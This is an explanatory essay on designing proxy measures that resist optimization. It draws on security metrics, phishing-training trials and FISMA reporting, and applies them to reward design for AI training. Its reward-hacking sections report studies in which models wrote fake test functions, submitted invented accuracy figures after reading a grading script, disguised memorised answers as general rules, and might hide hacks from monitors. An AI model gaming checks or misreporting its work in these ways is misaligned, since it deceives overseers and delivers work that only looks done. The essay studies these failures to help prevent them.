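# Designing proxy measures that hold up under optimization: lessons from security metrics for reward design

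## How optimization breaks a measure, and what security practice advises

A proxy measure is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. For example, exam results are a proxy for learning, and the length of a waiting list is a proxy for the quality of a hospital. Information security relies heavily on proxies because its goal is largely that certain events, such as successful break-ins and data leaks, do not happen.

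Suppose a company wants its computers to withstand attack. This *goal* can't be measured directly, so the head of security reports a *proxy*, the percentage of known software flaws that the company's technicians have patched (repaired by installing an update). If the board ties the IT department's bonus to that percentage, the department becomes the *optimized party*, meaning the person, organization, product or AI model that gains when the number goes up. The *optimization pressure* is how hard and how long the department searches for ways to raise the number. A weekly review with jobs at stake creates much more of this pressure than a small yearly bonus.

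Before the bonus, the percentage was informative because departments that patched more were probably better run in other ways too. The bonus gives technicians reasons to patch the easy flaws and leave the dangerous ones, to argue that a flaw does not apply to them, or to scan less often so that they find fewer flaws. These problems start when a measure is tied to a target. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a measure, which is a value that results from measurement, from a metric, which is used to track progress and improve performance against a set target.

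### Goodhart's law and the ways a measure fails

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it a year later. The social scientist Donald Campbell had meanwhile reached a similar conclusion: the more weight decisions put on a social indicator, the more people corrupt it.

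Goodhart's law does not specify when a measure will fail, or how badly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) made it more useful by separating four mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

The mildest problem is imperfect correlation, which they call regressional. Selecting for a high score also selects for whatever else raises scores. Height correlates with basketball skill, but a coach who picks only by height will miss the best players, even among the very tall. Similarly, the departments at the top of a patching table include both careful ones and ones whose software happens to be easy to update. This effect occurs with every inexact measure, but it is also the easiest to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in building AI agents, recommends the ordinary statistical correction of discounting extreme scores, because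 they can be expected to overstate the truth.

Extrapolation to extremes is a worse problem, in which optimization pushes a proxy beyond the range where people learned how it relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so the usual link between measured wind speed and damage fails in the storms that matter most. For the patching department, going from 50 to 80 percent may steadily improve protection, while going from 98 to 100 may mean installing untested updates on machines that must keep running. *Embedded Agency* describes this failure as harder to foresee than imperfect correlation, because behavior changes sharply as optimization grows stronger and the earlier data contain no sign of it.

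A measure can also be correlated with its goal without affecting it. A well-staffed department patches quickly and also watches its network closely, so patching and safety rise together, but paying for patches does not hire anyone to watch the network. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the causal failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version from AI training. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a program that learns to predict which answers people like may come to treat length as a sign of quality. Training a model to score well on that program's predictions then yields longer answers that are no better.

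The last failure is deliberate gaming, in which the optimized party has its own aims and acts on what it knows about the measure. The standard example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras, a story Manheim and Garrabrant also hedge. Gaming is more a way of triggering the other failures on purpose than a separate mechanism, since a gamer can seek out the extreme region or break the causal link directly. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left gaming out because the models it studied were not capable enough to do it. That reason no longer holds for leading models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 of them multi-step computer tasks that contained shortcuts. In 72 percent of the episodes where a model exploited a shortcut, its written reasoning included an explicit rationale for doing so.

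### The measure as goal plus error

All of this fits into one line of algebra:

M = G + E

M is the measure, G is the goal, and E is the error, meaning everything that changes M without changing G. Optimization pressure acts on M, and whether it also improves G depends on how G and E behave when M gets large.

In pure selection, someone picks the highest scores from a large pool and nobody games the measure. If G and E are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected goal among cases scoring above a high threshold *m* is roughly *m* × a/(a + b), where a is the variance of the goal and b the variance of the error. If the goal's variance is three times the error's, about three quarters of a very high score comes from the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. Among the top scorers, the correlation between M and G fades towards zero, so the measure no longer separates excellent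 cases from very good ones, but selecting on it still raises the goal.

When errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, a huge score almost always comes from a huge error. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors also tend to accompany low values of the goal, and the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(k−1), where *m* is the threshold and k describes the shape of the error's tail. For k = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. They assume the link between large errors and low goal values, and that assumption makes harm easier to produce. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a related pattern in the same basic model: a weak effect with normally distributed errors, and a negative correlation between measure and goal among the top scores when the error's tail is a power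 law thicker than the goal's. For a designer, the largest possible error therefore matters more than the typical one. Real scores usually have a ceiling, so the limits in these proofs do not apply literally, but a check that can give full marks to worthless work raises a similar concern.

Besides being selected, an optimized party works to raise its score, which takes effort. Suppose the IT department faces 1,000 flaws. Patching takes one hour each for 700 of them and twenty hours each for the other 300, which are in old systems. The department may also record a flaw as "handled by other means", which counts as patched and takes two hours of paperwork. Up to 70 percent, the quickest way to gain a percentage point is to patch ten easy flaws, which takes ten hours. After that, each point takes 200 hours by patching or 20 by paperwork, and the bonus is the same either way. So the department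 files paperwork for the remaining 300 flaws, and its score rises to 100 percent while protection stays where it was after the 700th patch. This takes 1,300 hours in total, whereas patching every flaw would have taken 6,700.

Optimization pressure raises whichever part of M is easier to raise at the moment. A proxy can therefore work well for years and then fail suddenly, once the easy real gains have run out. The designer can make real gains easier to achieve or make error harder to increase. Most of the advice below is about making error harder to increase.

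The goal can also fall, because hours spent on paperwork are taken from something else. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) formalizes this, building on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In the model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let *w* be how much the designer values a quality, *r* how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, how far the agent's behavior follows the evaluation rather than the designer's real wishes. The agent weights a measured quality at λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* and an unmeasured one at (1 − λ)*w*. For any λ above zero, it puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than an ideal agent with the same budget would. The proof is sound, but the ideal agent is a demanding benchmark, and the result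 doesn't establish whether a flawed measure is better than no measure, though it often is.

Experiments support the view that language models exploit a measure more often when the honest task is harder, and less often when the exploit is harder. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text versions of puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, including a hidden file with the answer. They then made the puzzles harder in five steps, by allowing fewer guesses or adding disks. Across most of the five models and three games, the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut rose with every step. Thaman instead made the test environment harder to exploit, for instance by removing the grader's files from the model's reach. This cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7 percent, without reducing success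 at the tasks. Both studies tested models after training, so they don't show how training produced this behavior.

### Where the advice comes from

The practices examined in the following sections originated outside computer security. One main source is *Goodhart's Law*, a 2022 report by Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues from the American defense research organization CNA. The report discusses numbers such as body counts in Vietnam and the readiness rates of fighter aircraft. It distinguishes measures of effectiveness, which capture the desired effect, from measures of performance, which only correlate with it. In security, the share of attacks that fail is a measure of effectiveness, while the share of flaws patched is a measure of performance. Measures of effectiveness are hard to manipulate, but they are also hard to obtain and sometimes impossible even to define, so analysts settle for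 measures of performance, which are easier to manipulate.

The other source, *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), is more general. It draws on education, medicine, business and academia, and describes the drawbacks of each remedy. Manheim judges a metric by seven qualities: cost, availability, immediacy, simplicity, fairness, trust and resistance to corruption. No strategy improves all seven. The table pairs CNA's nine recommendations to analysts, some of them grouped, with the closest items on Manheim's list.

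| What Stumborg and colleagues recommend | Nearest strategy in Manheim | Cost or limit that Manheim names |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer measures of effectiveness to measures of performance | Think through how the measure causes or reflects the goal | Measures that fit the goal usually cost more than convenient ones |
| Help customers set authoritative definitions that are hard to manipulate | Clarify the goal; settle conflicts by structured discussion | Long and costly analysis, out of proportion for small problems |
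| Generate new data scientifically; avoid data prone to manipulation; use data that the measured organization did not produce | Find new data sources | New sources fail in unfamiliar and less obvious ways |
| Collect data secretly or after the activity | Secret metrics; choosing the metric afterwards | Secrecy wears off; a late choice looks unfair and delays feedback |
| Measure all relevant characteristics, not a few | Diversification and aggregation | More complexity, and designers must check every added measure for gaming |
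| Randomize the measures over time | Randomization | Rewards fit the goal less closely and may seem unfair |
| Wargame or red-team the measure | "Pre-gaming": imagine how people would cheat | Rules added against cheating can dictate methods and stifle innovation |

Manheim's list also has entries with no counterpart among the nine. Human judgment can supplement the numbers, though it takes people's time and invites some flattery of the judges. Regular reviews can catch a metric that has drifted. A designer can reward reaching a standard instead of every further point, which limits the pressure, but the limit may itself become a target. When regulators capped the duty hours of airline crews, for example, airlines tried to schedule staff as close to the cap as they could. The designer can also stop tying rewards to the metric and use it only for diagnosis. AI training applies the same idea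 with held-out measures, which developers compute but never use as reward.

Manheim's article is a perspective based on cases, and CNA's recommendations are professional advice. Neither shows how much a given practice helps, so that evidence has to come from fields that use the practices, such as information security. Security practitioners apply nearly everything in the table to their own measures. They also tie those measures to what attackers do, a practice that neither list contains.

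### Reward as a measure

Training an AI model is also optimization, in the literal sense. A language model produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities computed from its internal numbers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the *reward*, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model, seen as a rule for choosing what to do next, is called the *policy*. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when training raises the reward in a way that does not serve the goal.

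*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), sorts training methods by where the reward comes from. For tasks whose results a machine can check, it comes from a *verifier*, a program that runs tests on the code or compares the answer with the right one. For tasks that call for taste or judgment, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the *reward model*, to score each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. Developers train the policy against those scores, usually with a penalty for straying far from the model that training started with. This penalty resembles Manheim's advice to limit maximization.

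Reward models and verifiers are both proxies, and both discard information. A reward model reduces everything people care about in an answer to one number. A verifier that checks only final answers gives the same reward to a valid derivation and a lucky guess. Its typical error is the false positive, in which it accepts bad work as good.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small open models on programming problems. In one set-up, the instructions mentioned that a function called run_tests() would judge the solution but did not show the function, so a model could write its own version and the verifier would run it. An attempt earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if it either solved the problem or passed the run_tests() check.

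The training method scores each attempt against others at the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that sixteen attempts at a hard problem all compile, but fifteen fail and one writes a fake test. The fake earns 3.5 against 0.5 for the rest, which puts it 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and training pushes the policy towards it in proportion to that score. If four of the fifteen had solved the problem honestly, all five successes would score only 1.5, and four fifths of the total push would go to honest work. Training therefore reinforces a rare exploit most strongly where honest success is rarest. Deng and colleagues suspect a similar effect in one of their results. Training that began with easy problems led to hacking earlier than many other orderings did, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped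 together at the end.

There is some evidence that training on rewards makes models more prone to exploits in general. Thaman compared two models with the same design and initial training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was then trained by reinforcement learning, exploited shortcuts in 13.9 percent of cases, while DeepSeek-V3, which was then trained mainly on examples, did so in 0.6 percent. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the gap, though large, does not isolate the effect of reward.

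### An organization and a policy compared

Whether advice written for organizations carries over to a policy depends on what the optimized party can know about the measure, how many attempts it makes, whether a threat can deter it, and how fast the designer can change the rules.

Staff in an organization usually learn how they are measured by reading the definition, remembering what counted last year and talking to colleagues elsewhere. A policy may receive no description of its measure, and for many exploits it doesn't need one, because every reward carries a little information about the measure and this accumulates over training. Manheim's warning that secrecy wears off as people receive rewards applies especially strongly here. Models with access to files can also read the measure directly. In one of Thaman's tasks, which asked for a trained prediction program and its accuracy figures,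 DeepSeek-R1-Zero opened the checking script, worked out that the script never loaded the program, and submitted invented figures with an empty file.

The designer can also learn more about the evaluator than a manager can. Wang and Huang point out that nobody can write down how a human evaluator's judgment responds to each quality of someone's work, but a reward model is a mathematical function that its designer can inspect. The designer can therefore calculate which qualities the model overvalues before training starts. This calculation still requires an estimate of how much the designer really values each quality, which is no easier to make for AI than for anything else.

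Companies and training runs differ most clearly in the number of attempts. A department that reports quarterly gets four tries a year. Deng and colleagues carried out 325 training runs with more than 19.3 million attempts in total, or about 59,000 per run, using fewer than a thousand programming problems and models that are tiny by current standards. A loophole that turns up once in a thousand attempts might never occur to a company's staff, but it would turn up dozens of times in a run of that size, even if training never reinforced it. Within a single problem, going from 16 attempts to 64 raises the chance of hitting such a loophole from 1.6 to 6.2 percent, and Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per problem can make hacks reach half of all attempts sooner. Some policies that hardly hacked at first quickly learned to do so once training was under way, so a low starting rate did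 not guarantee safety.

Threats can deter people before anyone carries them out. A technician who has heard of one dismissal for falsified records may never falsify any. Reward alone doesn't deter a policy this way, because training changes the policy in response to the rewards its attempts received, so a punishment that no attempt incurs has no effect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues more generally that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem, however it is described.

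Language models can read, so a threat in their instructions might deter them from hacking. Roth and colleagues told models that they would be punished for losing, or replaced if they failed. This barely changed the rate of hacking, and two of the five models hacked less under the heavier threats. Because the threats were against losing rather than cheating, the experiment tested how models respond to pressure and did not test deterrence. Explicit bans on hacking worked better, lowering the rate in every model, though not to zero. A penalty built into the reward does affect what a model learns, but Deng and colleagues warn that when a monitor's verdict feeds into the reward, models may learn to disguise the hack.

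A reward designer can change a measure much faster than a company can. A company that changes its bonus scheme must explain the change, respect contracts and perhaps wait for the next financial year, and its employees will remember any trick they have learned. A reward designer can edit the reward between training steps without giving notice, and can restart a spoiled run from a saved copy. The designer can also leave the reward unchanged and alter other parts of training. Deng and colleagues reordered the same training problems and delayed the onset of widespread hacking by 96.6 percent on average, compared with four ordinary orderings.

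A designer can fix only the loopholes that someone has noticed, and Deng and colleagues cite reports of exploits appearing faster than developers could filter or repair them. Wang and Huang's model suggests that repairs will fall further behind as policies use more tools. They assume that each tool, and some fraction of all pairs of tools, adds an aspect of quality that can go wrong. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so a team that doubles its checking when the tools double will cover a smaller share of what can go wrong.

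## Measuring outcomes instead of activity

The IT department in the patching example reached 100 percent because its bonus depended on what it recorded, and paperwork counted as much as a repair. A common remedy is to measure results instead of work. An *activity measure* counts work done, such as flaws patched or training courses completed. An *outcome measure*, which Stumborg and colleagues call a measure of effectiveness, measures the result the work is meant to produce. Paperwork doesn't stop attackers, so an outcome measure should be harder to raise without serving the goal. Security organizations have heard this advice for decades, but many still count activity.

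### What security organizations measure

Schroeder and colleagues sort security measures into four types. *Implementation* measures record whether safeguards are in place, usually as a percentage, such as the share of servers with the standard configuration. *Effectiveness* measures show whether those safeguards work, such as the share of each year's incidents caused by badly configured access controls. *Efficiency* measures concern speed, such as the average time to respond to an incident. *Impact* measures cover the consequences for the organization, including money saved, fines paid and public trust. Implementation measures are activity measures, while effectiveness and impact measures are meant to measure outcomes.

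It is easy to measure activity by mistake, and even this guide does it. Its general example of an impact measure is the percentage of the budget that goes to security, which is an input. Its example of a good metric for security training is the completion rate together with quiz results. That example is meant to show that numbers are better than labels such as "low" and "high", but neither number measures whether employees behave more safely.

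US federal agencies have struggled with the same problem. A 1993 law required them to report results instead of completed tasks, and FISMA, a 2002 law that Congress updated in 2014, required them to report on information security every year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees this reporting, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the system for Congress. GAO's *Information Security* (2009) found that agencies tended to rely on compliance measures, which track whether they followed policies and legal requirements. The measures OMB required did not show whether safeguards worked. GAO's *Federal Information Security* (2013) again described the metrics as focused mainly on compliance. In fiscal 2012, 23 of the 24 major agencies had weaknesses in the controls that limit or detect access to their computers.

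In 2013, GAO recommended metrics that inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, could use to report on effectiveness. It also recommended additional compliance metrics. GAO closed both recommendations as implemented in fiscal 2016.

The new metrics still drew criticism. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) criticized the inspectors' final grade of "effective" or "not effective" as too coarse to distinguish between agencies. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024), a separate report, found that inspectors had judged 15 of 23 civilian agencies ineffective for fiscal 2022. Agencies and inspectors also told GAO that some metrics were not useful because they did not always evaluate security programs accurately.

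The *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out the current scheme, in which inspectors rate each part of a security program on five levels. An agency that carries out its policies consistently but lacks measures of whether they work reaches only level 3. OMB considers security effective from level 4, which requires an agency to collect measures of effectiveness and use them to make changes. This is better than counting policies, but the rating still depends on how the agency handles measurement, so an agency could meet the description of level 4 and still suffer frequent break-ins. The guidance partly makes up for this by directing inspectors to consider penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and the incidents of the past year.

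An agency can also comply with security requirements without having effective security. In an audit published by the Federal Housing Finance Agency's inspector general, an outside auditor concluded that the agency had complied with FISMA and related policies but that its security programs were not effective (FHFA OIG, 2026).

GAO's more recent recommendations have had mixed results. It closed one from 2022 after OMB's 2025 guidance encouraged inspectors to judge agencies by risk and practical security outcomes instead of strict compliance. The recommendation for a more precise grading scale was still open in August 2026, and OMB has told GAO that it plans no action. GAO's two 2024 recommendations, for metrics that address the causes of ineffective programs and are clearly linked to performance goals, were also open at its last update. OMB had planned to re-evaluate the metrics for fiscal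 2026, but in March 2026 it told inspectors to use the 2025 set again.

FISMA may still have helped. Officials at all 24 major agencies told GAO that the law had made their security programs more effective, 14 of them to a great extent. But they were describing their own programs, and GAO did not test in any of its reports whether higher compliance scores lead to fewer successful attacks. Experiments on security training come closer to testing this.

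### Two trials of phishing training

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers require annual security training and also send employees fake phishing emails. An employee who clicks the link in one sees a page of advice, which the industry calls embedded training. The share of training completed measures activity, while the share of people who click is closer to an outcome measure.

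*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, compared the two at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the hospital sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees, each of whom received one a month. It randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. In each of the other four groups, those who clicked saw one kind of training: a standard page of tips, a standard interactive exercise, or a version of either that discussed the email they had just fallen for. Within each group, employees received the emails in one of four orders, so that the researchers could separate the effect of training from the effect of a particular email.

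Recent annual training made no detectable difference to how often employees clicked. On average, 83.7 percent of employees were up to date with the training, which would look good in a compliance report. But those who had finished the course within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year. Each additional 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998, which is indistinguishable from no effect and, if anything, is the opposite of the increase expected if the training helped and then wore off. The hospital did not randomize when employees took the course. The timing depended largely on when they had joined, but overdue employees may have differed in other ways.

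The embedded training, which was randomized, had a small effect. Employees in the four training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, and their odds of clicking were 9.5 percent lower. The choice of email mattered far more. Across all recipients, the click rate ranged from 1.8 percent for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8 percent for one about vacation policy. The table compares the groups for six of the ten emails.

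| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, range across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrollment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

One reason for the small effect is that few people received much training. Only employees who clicked saw the training page, and in a typical month that was about a tenth of the workforce. Depending on the format, between 37 and 51 percent of training sessions ended immediately, and employees completed only 24 percent of all sessions. Avoiding one email was also a weak sign that an employee would avoid later ones. After the first month 9.7 percent of employees had clicked, and by the eighth month 56 percent had done so at least once.

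The results for completed sessions are a reason not to use completion as a measure. Employees who had finished an interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of later clicking than those who had received one but not finished it. For the static pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5 percent higher odds. Neither figure establishes cause and effect, because employees chose whether to finish. Employees also received a session only after falling for a fake email, so a manager whose bonus depended on the number of completed sessions would gain whenever more people clicked.

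Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, repeated the test at an American financial technology company with 12,511 employees, this time with the training first. One group watched lectures and took a quiz, another also did interactive exercises, and a control group received no training until after the study. Each employee then received one of nineteen fake emails, which security staff had graded with the Phish Scale. This scale, from the same institute as the measurement guide, rates an email as harder to detect when it has fewer visible warning signs and better fits the recipient's normal work.

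Training did not significantly affect whether employees clicked or reported the email. Trained employees clicked 10.5 percent of the time and untrained ones 9.8 percent. Difficulty did affect click rates, which rose from 7.0 percent for easy emails to 8.7 percent for medium ones and 15.0 percent for hard ones.

This study is better evidence about the effect of email difficulty than about the effect of training. Regulations required the company to train most of its staff, so the control group had only 462 people. The estimated difference between trained and untrained employees therefore has a margin of error of almost three percentage points, and a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego could easily go undetected. There was some sign that training helped more with the hardest emails, but that comparison splits the already small control group into three.

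Together, the trials suggest that completing training predicts little about who will click. Training can still teach people something. Ho and colleagues point out that earlier laboratory studies, in which volunteers sometimes spent fifteen minutes on the material, often found clear benefits. A completion record doesn't distinguish a volunteer who spent fifteen minutes on the material from an employee who rushed through it.

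The click rate has a different weakness because it depends on who picks the email. Suppose a security manager at the hospital had sent everyone the vacation email in January and the password email in December. The click rate would have fallen from about 31 percent to 2 percent without anyone learning anything. That drop is seventeen times the effect of the training. Rozema and Davis warn that a company with a target of around 2 percent can meet it by sending easy emails, and Schroeder and colleagues caution that a poorly designed phishing test may produce a better result while revealing less. In M = G + E, the ease of the email is part of the error, and the manager can easily increase it. A control group that receives the same emails removes this error from the comparison, and a standard difficulty scale reduces it.

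### Why security still counts activity

The outcome that companies care about most is whether attackers break in, and for any one company this is rare. Suppose that 4 percent of companies suffer a serious breach each year and that a new safeguard cuts this to 2 percent. A researcher wants to detect the improvement by comparing companies with and without it. The usual standard allows a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and requires an 80 percent chance of finding a real one (the power). The number of company-years needed in each group is approximately

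n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two breach rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The first factor is about 7.85. The expression in square brackets is 0.0384 + 0.0196 = 0.058, and dividing it by 0.02² gives 145. The result is about 1,140 company-years in each group, or 2,280 in total. Even this is optimistic, because it treats companies as independent, when many of them use the same software and face the same attackers.

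A large insurer might have that much data, but a single company never will. At an annual breach rate of 4 percent, a company has a 66 percent chance of going ten years without a breach. At 2 percent, the chance is 82 percent. Ten years without a breach is therefore the most likely result either way, and is weak evidence of the security team's quality.

Rare outcomes also make poor incentives. If the board pays a bonus for every year without a breach, a careless team with a 4 percent annual chance of a breach collects it in about 96 years out of 100, and a careful team with a 2 percent chance collects it in about 98. The difference is too small to pay for much extra work.

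The same formula shows why researchers can study clicks. Detecting a halving of a rate p takes roughly 47/p − 39 observations in each group, which is about 80 when p is 40 percent and 11,700 when p is 0.4 percent. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,693 employees per group to detect a five-point change in clicks, under stricter requirements than in the breach example. The hospital could supply that many in a single month. A fake phishing email in effect makes a rare outcome common enough to measure, but it also lets somebody decide how hard the test is.

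Outcome data can also mislead. A company counts only the break-ins it discovers, so better monitoring can make its record look worse, and rewarding a low count gives staff a reason not to look. Schroeder and colleagues consider incident data suspect when only a few parts of an organization report incidents. Activity is easy for an outsider to confirm. An auditor can check that a training course took place, and laws such as the American health privacy rules require the course whether or not it works.

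Some activity measures are also worth keeping. Schroeder and colleagues expect organizations to continue collecting implementation measures indefinitely, since these show which safeguards are in place and where work remains. After a breach, a list of unpatched machines helps explain what happened. Such a list does little harm as long as nobody's pay depends on it.

### Outcome rewards and step-by-step rewards

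Reward designers face a similar choice. An *outcome reward* depends only on the end result, such as whether the final answer is right or the program passes its tests. A *process reward* scores the steps along the way, usually with a *process reward model*, a second model that evaluates whether each step is sound. Like a completion rate in security, a process reward gives credit for work done toward a result, and it can keep rising when the result does not improve. The two differ in that a process reward depends on how good the steps look, while a completion rate only counts them.

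*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, provides much of the case for outcome rewards. When a rule-based program checks answers to mathematics problems, at least 99 percent of the answers it accepts are correct. It usually errs by rejecting correct answers, about 7 to 14 percent of them on average, often because of their format. On general science questions, it rejects around half of the correct answers. These rejections slow learning and can lower the final result, but they don't teach the policy to produce bad work. An outcome reward also lets the policy find methods its designers never thought of.

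Some false positives do no damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, programming tests that accepted some wrong solutions inflated the reward during training but did not change accuracy on separate problems, because the policy did not learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

An outcome reward fails when the result it checks is not quite the result the designer wants. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary verifier checks that the model's rule gives the right label for every train in the puzzle. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a general rule.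 Some models disguised the list as a rule, for instance by writing that a train is eastbound if it has this particular car or that one.

To catch these answers, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. They called an answer a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

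OpenAI's GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts in the 1,000 puzzles, but the much smaller GPT-5 nano took 368, including 184 in the 250 hardest. Together, all the models took 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it used more computation, going from none at its lowest reasoning setting to 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest. Models without this type of reward training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took none.

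This comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained these models, so Helff and colleagues had to assume how. Two open models, both called OLMo 3, had received such training but took no shortcuts. The larger one's successor, OLMo 3.1, was trained the same way for longer and took 13 shortcuts, which fits the idea that shortcuts appear as optimization pressure accumulates.

Helff and colleagues' training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a small OLMo 3 model on the puzzles, changing only the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the reward and the score on the stricter renamed check rose together until about step 250. Then the reward kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. With the stricter check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covered one small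 model and one kind of puzzle, but because only the verifier differed, it is good evidence that the reward caused the shortcuts.

The stricter verifier also checks only the final answer, so the fix here was a better outcome measure and didn't require inspecting the model's reasoning. The fix is incomplete because renaming doesn't change colors or shapes, so a long rule that describes each eastbound train by its exact combination of cars would still pass. Testing the rule on trains the model has never seen would catch more such rules.

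### The case for scoring steps

Besides rewarding lucky guesses, an outcome reward often provides no information on hard problems. The training method described earlier compares each attempt with others at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all receive the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. Suppose a policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time and makes sixteen attempts. The chance that all sixteen fail is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85 percent, so most of the computation spent on that problem is wasted. A process reward could still be higher for attempts that went wrong late than for those that went wrong immediately.

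A process reward model is also a learned proxy, with weaknesses that a policy can find. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained a policy against such a model and then rephrased the policy's answers. Rephrasing should preserve the logic, yet 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of what the policy had learned was evidently a writing style that the reward model scored highly. In another study, a small policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 71 to 31 percent when it was trained on rewards from a process reward model. One reward model that had withstood deliberate attacks was still hacked in training, so testing beforehand doesn't necessarily help.

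These failures look worse than the one in the train puzzles, where the stricter score levelled off. On GSM8K, the policy lost an ability it already had. Two experiments are too few to establish a general difference, but one is plausible because a model that judges every step can be exploited at any of them, while a rule-based check of the final answer leaves few ways to earn reward without solving the problem.

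One design combines an outcome reward with a process reward model. The policy receives the outcome reward whenever at least one attempt at a problem succeeds, and the training program uses the process reward model only when every attempt fails. Gupta and Joshi report that this avoided the hacking that occurred when the process reward model supplied the reward by itself. It probably worked because a polished but wrong answer can never outscore a correct answer to the same problem. Security teams can use implementation measures in a similar way, consulting a list of unpatched machines when outcome data are uninformative. However, the design does not correct errors in the outcome check, and the evidence for it comes from a single study.

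### Fast outcomes and slow ones

The advice to measure outcomes transfers well to tasks whose results are quick and easy to check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, programs with good tests and formal proofs. It works better here than in security because there are far more outcomes to observe. A single company would need more than a thousand years to collect the 1,140 observations, which are a small part of one training run. The small runs by Deng and colleagues described earlier included about 59,000 attempts each.

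Training also corrects for easy problems, which are the equivalent of easy phishing emails, by comparing the reward for each attempt with the average for the same problem. An easy problem raises both the score and the average, so it gives no attempt an advantage. The control group at the hospital served the same purpose, since it received the same emails as everyone else. However, this comparison protects only the training signal, and a reported rise in a model's pass rate from 40 to 60 percent may still come from a switch to easier problems.

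The designer of a fast outcome reward still has to make sure that the check covers the whole goal. Correct labels don't guarantee a rule, nor do passing tests guarantee a working program, even when the policy hasn't altered the tests. Where a stricter check of the result is available, as it was for the trains, it is better to start with that than with a model that grades the steps.

The advice to measure outcomes transfers poorly when outcomes are slow. Designers can't learn whether a program will be easy to maintain in two years, or whether medical advice improved a patient's health, until long after the training run is over. They have to reward something available sooner, such as a reviewer's opinion of the code, which puts them in much the same position as the head of security who reports patching rates.

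Rare outcomes are hard to train on and measure even when they are immediate. Suppose that an AI agent wrongly deletes a user's files in one task out of 10,000. In groups of sixteen attempts, only about one group in 625 would contain such a deletion, so a penalty for it would seldom affect training. To confirm that a new version had halved the rate, a developer would need to run about 470,000 tasks on each version. That is feasible if each task takes a second, but at an hour per task it would take about 54 years of machine time per version. The developer would then have to build artificial situations that make deletion more likely, and the measured rate would depend on how strongly those situations encouraged it, just as the click rate in a phishing test depends on the email.

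## Taking measurements the measured party cannot alter

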